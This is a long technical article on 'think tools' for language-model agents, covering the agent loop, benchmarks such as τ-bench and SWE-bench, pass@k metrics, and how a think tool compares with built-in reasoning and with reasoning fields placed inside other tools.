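# The think tool for language-model agents: tools that record reasoning and plans without retrieving anything

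## How language-model agents use tools and how they are tested

A think tool is a function that an AI agent can call to write down a thought, and it does nothing else. Developers add one hoping that the recorded thought improves what the agent does next. To judge whether it does, readers need to know roughly how agents work and how researchers compare agents with and without the tool.

By itself, a language model can only take in text and continue it, piece by piece. An *agent* is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools, read the results and continue. The *harness* is the software around the model that offers the tools, executes the calls and assembles the text the model sees. The model's *context* is all the text it can read when it produces its next output.

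### One turn of the agent loop

Suppose a customer of an online shop wants to cancel a garden hose, one of several items in an order the shop has not yet processed. The case comes from *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026). The shop's rules and tools come from a test introduced in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024).

Before the model runs, the harness puts together a text with three main parts, which are instructions, tool definitions, and the conversation history, with the customer's new message at the end. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes these parts for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In the shop, the instructions are a written policy. The agent must establish the customer's identity from an email address, or from a name and zip code, and must get an explicit "yes" before any change to an order. It may cancel an order only while the order's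 status is "pending", and only for one of two reasons ("no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake").

A tool definition is a short structured text that gives a function's name, describes what it does in a few sentences, and lists its arguments. The definition of the shop's exchange tool, for example, lists four arguments (the order number, the items to give back, the new items and a payment method), and its description adds that an order allows only one exchange. The model sees the definition but not the function's code. Because the definition is text in the model's context, a developer can also use it to give the model instructions.

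To look up the order, the model outputs a *tool call*, a piece of structured text that names a tool, here `get_order_details`, and fills in the order number. The call has no effect until the harness runs it. As the programmer Simon Willison explains in a guide to coding agents, the harness extracts the request from the model's response, executes the function and returns the result. The harness then adds the call and its result to the history and sends the whole text back to the model.

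This repeats until the model ends the turn by writing a message to the user instead of a call. In the hose example, the order is pending and contains other items. The shop has a tool that cancels a pending order and a tool that swaps an item for another version of the same product, but none that removes a single item. In one run that Li and colleagues print, the agent told the customer that it could cancel only the entire order, and the customer decided to keep the order as it was. If the customer had agreed to cancel, the next turn would have contained a call to `cancel_pending_order`, which, unlike the lookup, would have changed the shop's database.

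Codex sends the complete conversation with every request, and Bolin points out that the old text is an exact prefix of the new text. The model's earlier writing can therefore influence a later step only because the harness puts it back into the context. Resending text costs money, and when Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4o as the shop's agent, input text accounted for 95.9% of the agent's cost, mostly because of the long policy and the tool definitions. The *context window*, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one request, also limits how much can be resent. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may keep earlier text only in condensed form.

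### Chain-of-thought prompting

A language model conditions each word it produces on all the words before it, including its own. Chain-of-thought prompting uses this by having the model write intermediate steps before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each math problem. One problem was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but with the worked examples it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the method more than doubled the success rate of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models, while small models gained nothing.

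Two control experiments in the same paper help explain why this works. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, which gave it extra computation but no content. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both variants did about as well as no reasoning, so for these models and problems the benefit depended on writing meaningful steps before the answer.

A single general prompt soon made worked examples unnecessary, and developers then began to fine-tune models for this kind of reasoning, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. But asking a model to reason does not always help. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) reports that, at one difficulty level of a spatial reasoning test, such a prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 percentage points. At a higher level, most of the 13 models produced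 valid JSON (a structured text format that tool calls also use) far less often when they reasoned first. Mistral-7B's share of valid output fell from 70.4% to 7.3%.

An agent can also write out its reasoning between actions. In a format called ReAct, the model writes a thought and then an action, both as plain text. Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with the same format without the thoughts and found that the thoughts consistently helped. With the strongest models, however, both formats did worse than function calling, the model's built-in way of calling tools. These results don't show whether an agent that already uses function calling would benefit from a place to write thoughts.

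### The benchmarks

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent measures the model and the harness together, which applies to every score below. To isolate the effect of one tool, researchers have to hold the rest of the harness fixed.

τ-bench is the most important benchmark for think tools. It simulates customer service in two settings, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. A second language model plays the customer, following a hidden instruction that specifies who the customer is and what they want. The agent has a written policy and can access the database only through its tools. A program then checks whether the final database matches the one correct outcome exactly and whether the agent's messages contained the information the customer needed. A task scores 1 if both conditions are met and 0 otherwise.

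The airline's rules are more intricate than the shop's. Free baggage, for instance, depends on both membership tier and cabin class. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate fell from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop and from 33.2% to 10.8% at the airline. Common sense is therefore much more useful to an agent in the shop than at the airline. Yao and colleagues also reviewed 36 failed shop conversations by hand. In 55% of them the agent had supplied a wrong argument or wrong information, in 25% it had made a wrong decision under the rules, and in 19% it had dealt with only part of a compound request. Pausing to check the rules and the list of requests might plausibly prevent some of these failures.

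The scoring can misjudge an agent's work. An agent that cancels an order without the required "yes" still passes if the final database is right. On the successor benchmark, τ2-bench, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a task in which it found a loophole in the airline policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, states that even after revisions the original contains tasks that are unsolvable or have no single correct outcome.

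**SWE-bench Verified** tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code, and has to produce a change that makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. The Verified version is a subset of 500 problems that software engineers reviewed for fairness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning it. Of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve, 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, and every frontier model that OpenAI examined had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. This contamination distorts comparisons between models more than comparisons of one model with and without a tool, where it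 affects both conditions. It can still hide a tool's effect, because extra thinking helps little when the model has memorized the solution.

**GAIA** has 466 questions with short, unambiguous answers that take reasoning, web browsing and other tools to find. In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) reported that people answered 92% correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. By late 2025, the best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 64.8% on the 165 questions with public answers.

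**ARC-AGI-1** is a set of 800 visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, typically three, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A harness can turn the puzzles into an agent task by letting the model write a program for the rule and run it on the example pairs.

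### Measuring success over repeated attempts

A model's output varies between runs, so the same agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time. Researchers therefore run each task several times and summarize the results in two ways. *Pass@k* (read "pass at k") is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. It is suitable when one good solution is enough, such as when writing a program that tests can verify. *Pass^k* ("pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. It suits customer service, where every customer expects the right outcome.

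If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are

$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}$ stands for the average over all tasks. The term $\binom{n}{k}$ counts the ways to pick k attempts out of n, and $\binom{c}{k}$ counts the picks that contain only successes.

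Take a single task with 6 successes in 8 attempts. For k = 1 both measures equal the plain success rate, 6/8 = 0.75. For k = 2 there are 28 possible pairs of attempts. In 15 of them both attempts succeeded, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 0.54. Only one pair consists of the two failures, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 0.96. The same eight attempts thus look mediocre by one measure and nearly perfect by the other. (Simply squaring 0.75 would give 0.56 for pass^2. That shortcut is correct when 0.75 is the true success rate, but on average it comes out too high when the rate is itself an estimate from a few attempts.)

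Averaged over many tasks, pass^k also depends on how the successes are spread across them. An agent that always solves three tasks out of four and never solves the fourth has a pass^1 and a pass^2 of 0.75. An agent that solves every task three times out of four has the same pass^1, but its pass^2 is 0.56. Real agents fall in between. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of shop attempts in 2024, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2%.

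Not every paper uses the labels this way. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) reports pass@2 as its main result, following the benchmark's custom of allowing two submissions per puzzle. A puzzle counts as solved if either submission is right. The paper's more elaborate agents choose both submissions from a larger pool of candidates, so the two are not independent attempts.

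Small differences in any of these scores may be due to chance, especially on τ-bench, which has few tasks. At a success rate near one half, the standard error of a single run is about 7 percentage points on the 50 airline tasks and nearly 5 on the 115 shop tasks. Repeating each task reduces the error from variation between runs, but not the error from having so few tasks.

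## What a trace-only tool is

When an agent calls a *trace-only tool*, the harness records the text that the agent wrote as the argument and does nothing else. The agent can read that text again at later steps. An ordinary tool, by contrast, either fetches something, as `get_order_details` does, or changes something, as `cancel_pending_order` does. The think tool is the trace-only tool whose argument is a free-form thought.

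### The definition in the model's context

The usual definition comes from τ-bench. Anthropic used it as the sample in a March 2025 post, and Willison (2025) quoted it in full in *The "think" tool*.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | `think` |
| Description, first sentence | "Use the tool to think about something." |
| Description, second sentence | The tool "will not obtain new information or change the database" and will "just append the thought to the log" |
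| Description, third sentence | "Use it when complex reasoning or some cache memory is needed." |
| Only argument | `thought`, a required piece of text, glossed as "A thought to think about" |

The `think` tool appears in the same list and format as the database tools, and the model chooses it the same way. Willison points out that the tool therefore relies on what a model has already learned about when to call tools.

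Without the second sentence of the description, a model might call `think` to look something up, or continue as if the call had changed an order. "The log" is the conversation history. The phrase "cache memory" is imprecise, because the standard tool has no storage of its own and the thought is kept only in the context.

Developers rewrite the tool's description for their own setting. For coding tasks, Anthropic made the description refer to the code repository instead of the database and gave two occasions for calling the tool. After finding the source of a bug, the agent should think of several fixes and judge which would be simplest and most effective. After receiving test results, it should think of ways to fix the failing tests. *Standard Tools*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, reproduces this version.

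The tool's only argument is free-form text, with no separate fields for a conclusion or a next action. Any text is valid, so a think call can't fail the way a lookup with a mistyped order number can.

### One call through the loop

In one conversation from APIGen-MT-5k, a set of agent conversations that Salesforce published, an airline customer named Olivia Martin wants to add a checked bag to a reservation. The agent calls `get_user_details` and `get_reservation_details`. Its context now shows that she is a silver member, that her ticket is in economy class, and that the reservation has no checked bags so far. The airline's policy, which includes the rule on free bags, has been in the context from the start.

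The agent then outputs a call to `think` containing a three-sentence thought. It reasons that a silver member in economy may check two bags for free and that the reservation has none yet, so adding one bag will cost nothing.

The harness would now query the database for a lookup, but it has nothing to run for `think` (Willison's summary is "This tool does nothing at all"). The agent loop still requires a result for every call, so the harness returns one, which developers have chosen differently. In an early version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness returned "Your thought has been logged.", according to *ThinkTool (Think)*, an outside analysis of that program's code. The Rust library rig-core returns the thought itself, and its source code includes a test that the output is identical to the input.

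Finally, the harness sends the whole text to the model again, with only the thought and the short answer added. In Olivia's case, the agent next called `update_reservation_baggages` with one bag in total and zero bags to charge for, as the thought had concluded. The example can't show whether the agent would have entered zero without the thought.

### Three conditions

A tool is trace-only if a call to it meets three conditions:

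1. The result contains nothing that is new to the context.
2. Nothing outside the conversation changes.
3. The argument remains readable to the agent at later steps.

In symbols, let $c_t$ be the context before the call, $x_t$ the argument, $r_t$ the result, and $s_t$ the state of everything outside the conversation, such as the airline's database. Then

$$r_t \in F \cup T(c_t, x_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t, \qquad c_{t+1} = (c_t, x_t, r_t)$$

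where $F$ is a set of fixed acknowledgements and $T(c_t, x_t)$ is the text already present in the context or the argument. Later contexts must also keep $x_t$.

The first condition restricts only the result. The thought is new text, and it may include a fact the model recalls from training that hasn't appeared in the conversation. The call doesn't check whether that fact is correct.

The second condition should allow logging that neither the task nor any later step of the agent depends on. Claude Code's version, for example, sent the length of each thought to an analytics service, which is strictly speaking an effect outside the conversation.

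The third condition holds only while the harness keeps think calls in the history. If the harness deleted old calls to save money, a thought could influence only the steps before its deletion. The same can happen when the harness condenses a long conversation.

Li and colleagues define the think tool in nearly the same way, but add that the user cannot see the thought. Products differ on this, so it is better left out of the definition. Claude Code, for example, showed thoughts to the user as a separate kind of message.

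*ReSpAct* (2024) describes agents that use free-form language either to reason privately or to speak to the user, for instance to ask a clarifying question. Asking a question differs from private reasoning because it usually brings back an answer, which is new information. An agent that asks a user how many bags she has is retrieving a fact, even though it hasn't queried a database.

### A lookup and a thought at the same step

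Suppose the agent has just read Olivia's request and hasn't looked anything up. If it calls `get_user_details`, the result includes her membership tier, "silver", which is only in the airline's records. If it calls `think` instead, it can guess the tier or note that it's missing, but it can't find out what it is.

Recording what information is missing can still be useful. *The think tool*, a ready-made script that adds the tool to an agent, includes sample thoughts for airline cases. In one of them, a customer wants three tickets to New York with two checked bags each. The thought lists the economy-class baggage fee for each membership tier, which is $150 for a regular member and nothing for a silver or gold member. The first two steps of its plan are to ask for the user ID and check the membership level, which the agent still has to look up.

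Once the agent has looked up the profile and the reservation, a second lookup would only return the same facts. The agent could still apply them wrongly, for example by using the allowance for regular members or overlooking bags that are already on the reservation. A think call lets the agent work through the rule before it puts a number into a call that charges a credit card.

A think call cannot correct a false fact, however. If the agent misread "silver" as "gold", it would reason from the wrong tier, and the harness would return the same acknowledgement as for a correct thought. The error would then appear in the context twice, the second time as a conclusion that later steps may rely on. Another lookup could expose the misreading, but if the database were wrong, the agent would need another source, such as the customer.

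Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) measured this division of labor in *ReAct*. They gave Google's PaLM-540B model questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining two or more Wikipedia passages. The model only reasoned in one condition and alternated written thoughts with Wikipedia searches in the other. The researchers then sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from each condition and labeled them by hand.

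| Among the incorrect answers | Reasoning only | Thoughts and searches |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 56% | 0% |
| Other errors of reasoning | 16% | 47% |
| Search returned nothing useful | – | 23% |
| Right answer in the wrong wording | 28% | 29% |

Searching removed the invented facts, but the model reasoned worse when it had to alternate between reasoning and searching, often because it repeated the same thoughts and actions in a loop. On HotpotQA, it scored 29.4% with reasoning only and 27.4% with searches. On FEVER, where the model has to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, it scored 56.3% with reasoning only and 60.9% with searches.

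In the same experiment, agents that could search but wrote no thoughts scored 25.7% on HotpotQA and 58.9% on FEVER, so adding thoughts raised each score by about two percentage points.

Thoughts made a larger difference in ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent finds and moves objects around a simulated household. Using the best of six prompts, the agent completed 71% of the games with thoughts and 45% without. In one game, an agent without thoughts kept acting as if a pepper shaker were in a sink. Writing a thought can plausibly prevent this kind of error, because the agent could have worked out from the text already in its context that the sink didn't contain one.

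Like the ReAct comparison on τ-bench, these results come from plain-text thoughts, so they don't show how much a think tool helps a current agent.

### Hard cases

Several tools resemble a think tool without being one. The table applies the three conditions to them, and the reasons follow.

| Tool | Result adds nothing new | Nothing outside changes | Argument stays readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No | Yes | Yes |
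| Memory file, writing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Memory file, reading back | Only if the text is still in the context | Yes | Yes |
| Note to another agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tool that echoes the thought | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool that echoes and counts thoughts | Except for the count | Except for the count | Yes |
| Tool that returns all earlier thoughts | Only if they are still in the context | No | Yes |
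| Tool that a further model run answers | No | Yes | Yes |

**Calculator.** One sample task in the Inspect manual has the model add 435678 and 23457 by running code on the model provider's server. The server keeps no files between calls, so nothing outside the conversation changes. But the calculator fails the first condition because the sum, 459135, wasn't already written in the context, even though it could be deduced from the numbers there. This distinction matters in practice because the calculator gives the right sum even when the model's own arithmetic would go wrong, while a thought contains only arithmetic that the model did itself.

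**Memory files.** Inspect's `memory()` tool lets a model create, read, edit and delete files in a directory. Writing a file changes a store outside the conversation, even if the harness returns only a confirmation. Reading a file brings in new text if the agent's original note has dropped out of the context, or if the developer filled the file before the task began, which Inspect allows. If the note is still in the context, reading the file only repeats it.

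By default, all agents working on one task in Inspect share a memory directory, so a helper agent can build on what the main agent recorded. To an agent writing a note there, the call can look exactly like a think call, because the agent gets a confirmation and can still see its own words. But the note can also enter another agent's context, and that agent may act on it.

A tool that echoes the thought, like rig-core's, meets all three conditions because every word of its result is already in the call. The model just processes the thought twice. Some "sequential thinking" servers also number the thoughts and return a running count. Strictly, the count breaks the first condition for the same reason as the calculator's sum, and the server has to store it. But the count describes only the agent's own thoughts, so an experimenter could reasonably treat such a server as a think tool.

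The version in Docker's *Think Tool*, which developers can add to agents they build with Docker's software, returns all the thoughts the agent has written in that conversation every time it is called, including those from before the harness condensed the history. The software can also keep them in a database across restarts. While the earlier thoughts are still in the context, the result only repeats text the model already has. After the history has been condensed, the call restores lost text, so the tool becomes a form of memory. Docker sets no limit on the stored thoughts and warns that they can outgrow the model's context.

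*Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti, 2025) describes four tools for solving math problems, each of which triggers a further model run: "understand question", "recall related", "examine answer" and "backtracking". When the model calls one, the harness pauses it and runs the same model in a separate context, with a prompt for that operation and only the input it needs. The harness then returns the output to the first run. No outside facts come in, since both runs use the same model, but the first run receives text that it didn't write and that wasn't already in its context.

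With the four tools, GPT-4.1's score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 43.3%. On another set of 50 math tasks, the "understand question" tool alone raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 52.8% to 79.5%. Each tool call ran the model again under a specialized prompt, and the models could also write code, so the gains are not evidence that recording a thought helps.

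*CORPGEN* (Jaye, Kumankumah et al., 2026) uses the term "cognitive tools" in a second sense, for functions that make an agent write plans, progress reports and reflections in a set structure. Calls to these functions stay within the agent's context and don't trigger a second model run, although some of what the agent writes goes into long-term memory.

The script that supplied the sample thoughts about baggage is the most misleading case. Its tool has the same name, description and argument as the standard definition, including the statement that the tool obtains no new information. But the code sends the thought to a model as a prompt and returns that model's answer. A reader who saw only the definition would wrongly classify the tool as trace-only. To know what an experiment with a "think tool" tested, a reader has to check what the harness does with the call.

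### From ReAct to the think tool

The idea of treating a thought as an action is older than the tool. In ReAct, Yao and colleagues start from an agent that receives an observation $o_t$ at each step and picks an action $a_t$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$, based on the context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

ReAct then enlarges the set of actions from $\mathcal{A}$ to $\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of all language. An action $\hat{a}_t$ from $\mathcal{L}$ is a thought. It does not change the environment, so no observation follows. It only changes the context, which becomes $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. This definition already contains the three conditions, the first in its strictest form, because a thought returns no result.

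ReAct also tried two ways of deciding when the agent thinks. In the question-answering tasks, the model wrote a thought before every action. In ALFWorld and in a simulated online shop, where a task can take many steps, the model chose when to write one. A think tool that the agent may call at will follows the second pattern.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) notes that, in practice, a ReAct agent's *think* action got the response "OK". That reply is the forerunner of the fixed acknowledgements that harnesses now return.

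In 2024, τ-bench made the thought a tool with its own definition, and Anthropic describes this tool as part of the benchmark's standard environment. Early Claude Code had a version for programming work that was inspired by the τ-bench tool, according to its internal description. This version was on only when both a setting on the user's computer and a switch controlled by Anthropic were on.

Anthropic's post of March 2025 made the tool widely known, mainly through the higher scores it reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The post recommends the tool for long chains of tool calls, settings with detailed policies, and sequences of decisions in which mistakes have serious consequences. It advises against the tool when a task needs only one call or several independent ones. Willison expected at the time that other companies' models would also benefit.

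Developers soon built the tool into general-purpose software. Inspect offers `think()` alongside its tools for web search, running code and editing files, and lets developers replace the tool's description. rig-core includes the τ-bench wording almost unchanged and names Anthropic's post as its source. Docker lets developers switch the tool on with one line, but calls it unnecessary for models with built-in reasoning. A note Anthropic later added to its post recommends extended thinking, its version of built-in reasoning, over a think tool in most cases.

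Think calls also appear in datasets, including many in the Salesforce conversations from which Olivia's case comes. *APIGen-MT-5k (OpenAI Format)*, a converted copy of that dataset, stores each thought in the reasoning field of the agent's next turn instead of in a tool call.

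## How a think tool differs from built-in reasoning

An agent without a think tool can still reason in writing. Many current models produce *built-in reasoning*, text that their developers trained them to write before or between their visible outputs. An agent can also reason in an ordinary message or inside the arguments of another tool call. A think tool is worth adding only if it does something these alternatives don't.

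### Four other places to reason

The agent had to work out whether Olivia Martin's extra bag was free. Before its first output, it had only her request and the airline's policy. Built-in reasoning could then plan the lookups but couldn't determine the fee, because the agent hadn't yet seen that she was a silver member flying economy. After the lookups, built-in reasoning between tool calls, known as *interleaved thinking*, could apply the policy to her booking.

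The agent could also write the same reasoning as ordinary text before its next call, where Olivia might see it. Or the developer could add a reasoning field to `update_reservation_baggages`, so that the agent explained the fee before filling in the number of bags to charge for.

The table compares a think tool with these four places. Providers charge by the *token* (a word or part of a word), and they charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads.

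| Place | Who triggers it | Trained for | Stays in the context | Who can read it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in reasoning before the first output | Developer's settings; the model often decides how much | Yes | During the turn; on newer models also afterwards | The model; the developer gets a summary or nothing | Written tokens, then read tokens while it is kept |
| Built-in reasoning between calls | Same settings; the model decides after each result | Yes | Same | Same | Same |
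| Text before a call | The model or an instruction | Not as a place for reasoning | Yes | Developer, often the user | Written tokens, then read tokens |
| Reasoning field in another tool | The developer adds it; the model fills it in | Usually not | Yes, if the harness keeps the full call | Developer | Same, plus longer tool definitions |
| Think tool | The model or an instruction | Usually not | Yes, if the harness keeps the call | Developer, sometimes the user | Same, plus a longer prompt and usually one more request per call |

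OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o3 and o4-mini to reason, according to its *Handling Function Calls with Reasoning Models* (2025). Developers have lost some control over whether built-in reasoning happens. They can't turn it off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's current documentation page *Thinking*. OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6.2 Astra that ask for no reasoning.

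Ordinary text before a tool call now mainly keeps the user informed. OpenAI recommends labeling it "commentary", because the system can treat the text as the final answer if the harness drops the label. Several recent Claude models write "progress updates" between calls, which Anthropic describes as notes for the person watching the agent rather than as reasoning. On some of these models, the API (the interface a harness uses to send requests to the model) may refuse a request that tries to make the model reveal its internal reasoning in its response text. It is unclear whether Anthropic would apply this rule to the argument of a think call.

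The costs are hard to compare in general. OpenAI says the built-in reasoning for one response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and both companies charge for all of it even when they hide it. A thought in a think call can be as short as Olivia's three sentences, but the call usually requires another pass through the loop. When Moghe and Chin removed the think tool from one part of their puzzle-solving agent, its cost fell by 32%, but its score fell too.

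### Anthropic's original distinction

In its March 2025 post, Anthropic distinguished extended thinking from the think tool by when the reasoning happens. Claude used extended thinking to plan before it began to respond, and the think tool to stop partway through and consider whether it had all the information it needed to continue. Anthropic described the reasoning in the tool as less comprehensive and more focused on newly discovered information, such as the results of tool calls. It recommended extended thinking for simple tool use and for math, physics and coding without tools.

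This distinction reflected a limit of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not support interleaved thinking, according to Anthropic's 2025 documentation. Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, likewise said in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new frontier models* (2025) that earlier models did all their reasoning before calling tools.

Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* illustrates the limit with a user who asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each, and how it compares with the monthly average. Without interleaved thinking, the model reasons only once, at the start, when it plans to multiply the numbers and then check the database. The calculator returns 7500, the database returns an average of 5200, and the model answers that the revenue is 44% above average. Both figures arrived after it had finished reasoning, so it had no separate step in which to work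 out the percentage. With interleaved thinking, it reasons after each result and works out the 44% before it answers.

A think tool could fill the same gap. The agent would call `think` after the database result, write out the comparison and then answer.

### Reasoning between tool calls

Anthropic removed the limit two months after its post. *Introducing Claude 4* announced models that could alternate between reasoning and tool use, at first as a test feature that developers had to enable.

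OpenAI's reasoning models already worked this way. In one of OpenAI's examples, o4-mini looked up internal ID numbers for Olympic host cities and then searched for recent Olympic news about each one. After the Vancouver search, a summary of its reasoning included a note that the Invictus Games were unrelated to the Olympics and should be left out. The model then searched for Sochi. It seems to have been sorting through search results, which is what Anthropic had intended the think tool for.

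Reasoning between calls is now automatic on every Claude model that supports *adaptive thinking*, a mode in which the model decides when and how deeply to think. Among older models, Claude Haiku 4.5 can't reason between calls at all, and according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude Opus 4.6 can't when the developer sets a fixed thinking budget.

Anthropic partly moved away from written thoughts in its tests of Claude 4. For SWE-bench Verified, it removed a "planning tool" it had given Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably the think tool from the March post. Without that tool or extended thinking, Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 72.7%. Because the models had also changed, we can't tell from these scores what effect removing the tool had.

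Anthropic ran τ-bench with extended thinking and also prompted the models to write down their thoughts separately from it. It raised the limit from 30 to 100 steps per conversation to make room for this writing. It reported no τ-bench scores without the prompt, so it's unclear whether the written thoughts improved results beyond extended thinking alone.

### How long the reasoning stays in the context

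Anthropic and OpenAI both now preserve built-in reasoning within a turn, which runs from a user's message to the agent's reply, including the tool calls in between. Anthropic requires the harness to send the reasoning back complete and unmodified with each tool result. OpenAI tells developers to do the same, so that the model can continue its reasoning after the call.

With Claude models before Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the API drops all earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message. The same happens by default with OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6.

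This mattered for customer-service tasks such as those in τ-bench's shop, where the agent needs a "yes" from the user before it exchanges items. That "yes" is a new user message, so if an older Claude model had used built-in reasoning to choose the items, that reasoning would no longer have been in its context when it made the exchange. A thought recorded in a think call would have remained, because the API treats it like any other tool call.

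Newer Claude models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns, and so do OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models unless the developer chooses otherwise. Several experiments suggest that this helps agents that use tools:

- *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping earlier reasoning improved the results of Qwen3 models by about 2–5% on multi-turn tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of function calling.
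- *DeepTool* (2026) describes a model trained to think between calls. Keeping its reasoning helped on all seven benchmarks, including a gain of 3.2% on MATH500, a set of math problems.
- *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports consistent gains on agent benchmarks, with the largest in software engineering and in searches that take many steps.

DeepTool and MiniMax-M2 were built to keep their earlier reasoning in context. Deleting it may have put them in a situation they weren't trained for, which could explain part of the difference.

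In ordinary conversation, the benefit of keeping earlier reasoning is doubtful. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash with and without its earlier reasoning. Keeping it lowered the average result in social role-play, emotional support and persuading people to donate, and raised it only in bargaining, from 0.51 to 0.57. Old reasoning can apparently make results worse, and the same could be true of old thoughts in think calls.

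A harness can also lose the reasoning by mistake. In November 2025, the company MiniMax wrote that many applications failed to send its M2 model's earlier reasoning back to the model (quoted in Willison, 2025). It mainly blamed OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface, which had no way to send reasoning back. Think calls avoid this problem because any harness that supports tools has to send tool calls back.

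### A reasoning field inside another tool

A developer can also collect reasoning without a separate call. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Augmented Function Calling*, add an argument named `think` to each existing tool. The model fills it in along with the ordinary arguments, and the harness removes it before it runs the function. If $f$ is the original function, $f'$ the version the model sees, $a$ the ordinary arguments and $z$ the reasoning, then

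$$f'(a, z) = f(a)$$

The field therefore can't change what a given call does. It can only change which arguments the model writes. With $c$ for the context, including the user's request, the method relies on

$$P(z, a \mid c) = P(z \mid c)\, P(a \mid c, z)$$

This statement about probabilities is true whether $z$ or $a$ is written first, but it describes the method only because the model writes $z$ first and then chooses $a$ with $z$ in its context. In the chain-of-thought experiments of 2022, reasoning written after the answer did not help, and a reasoning field placed after the other arguments probably wouldn't either.

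Each complicated argument gets its own reasoning field. In a database query, for example, the model can justify its choice of table separately from its choice of filter. A formula scores each argument by how much it depends on other arguments, how complex its data type is and how strict its validation is, and arguments that score above 0.6 out of 1 get a field.

A model fills in the reasoning field after it has chosen a tool, because the usual format puts the tool's name before its arguments. When the agent reasons about Olivia's bag inside `update_reservation_baggages`, it has already chosen to update the reservation. After a think call, it can still look something up or ask her a question instead.

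Wei, Peng and colleagues tested the method on ToolBench, which contains more than 16,000 real web APIs. The share of tasks completed rose for all seven models, by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points. GPT-4o went from 57.5% to 59.2% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 28.7% to 31.2%. When GPT-4o judged pairs of argument sets, it preferred the set written with reasoning in 69.6% of cases and the set written without it in 18.2%. The method typically lost on simple functions with a single argument, where the reasoning introduced needless complications.

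The agents in both conditions wrote ReAct thoughts between actions, so the gain came on top of reasoning they were already doing. But the researchers refined the wording of the fields over five rounds of feedback and apparently didn't tune the comparison agents in the same way, which could account for part of a two-point difference. All seven models date from 2024 and have no built-in reasoning. The experiment didn't include a separate think tool, so it can't show whether the fields or a think tool works better.

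### How the advice changed

Anthropic's note recommending extended thinking in most cases dates from 15 December 2025, according to a Japanese translation of the post. Anthropic had introduced interleaved thinking almost seven months earlier. In the note, Anthropic writes that extended thinking offers similar benefits to the think tool with "better integration and performance", but gives no figures. It left the rest of the post in place, including the advice to prefer the think tool for long chains of tool calls, so the page now gives conflicting recommendations.

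In April 2026, Docker still told developers to include the think tool in every agent, saying it significantly improved reasoning on complex tasks and added little overhead. Docker now recommends it only for models without built-in reasoning, which tend to be smaller or older, and names Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's o-series as models that don't need it.

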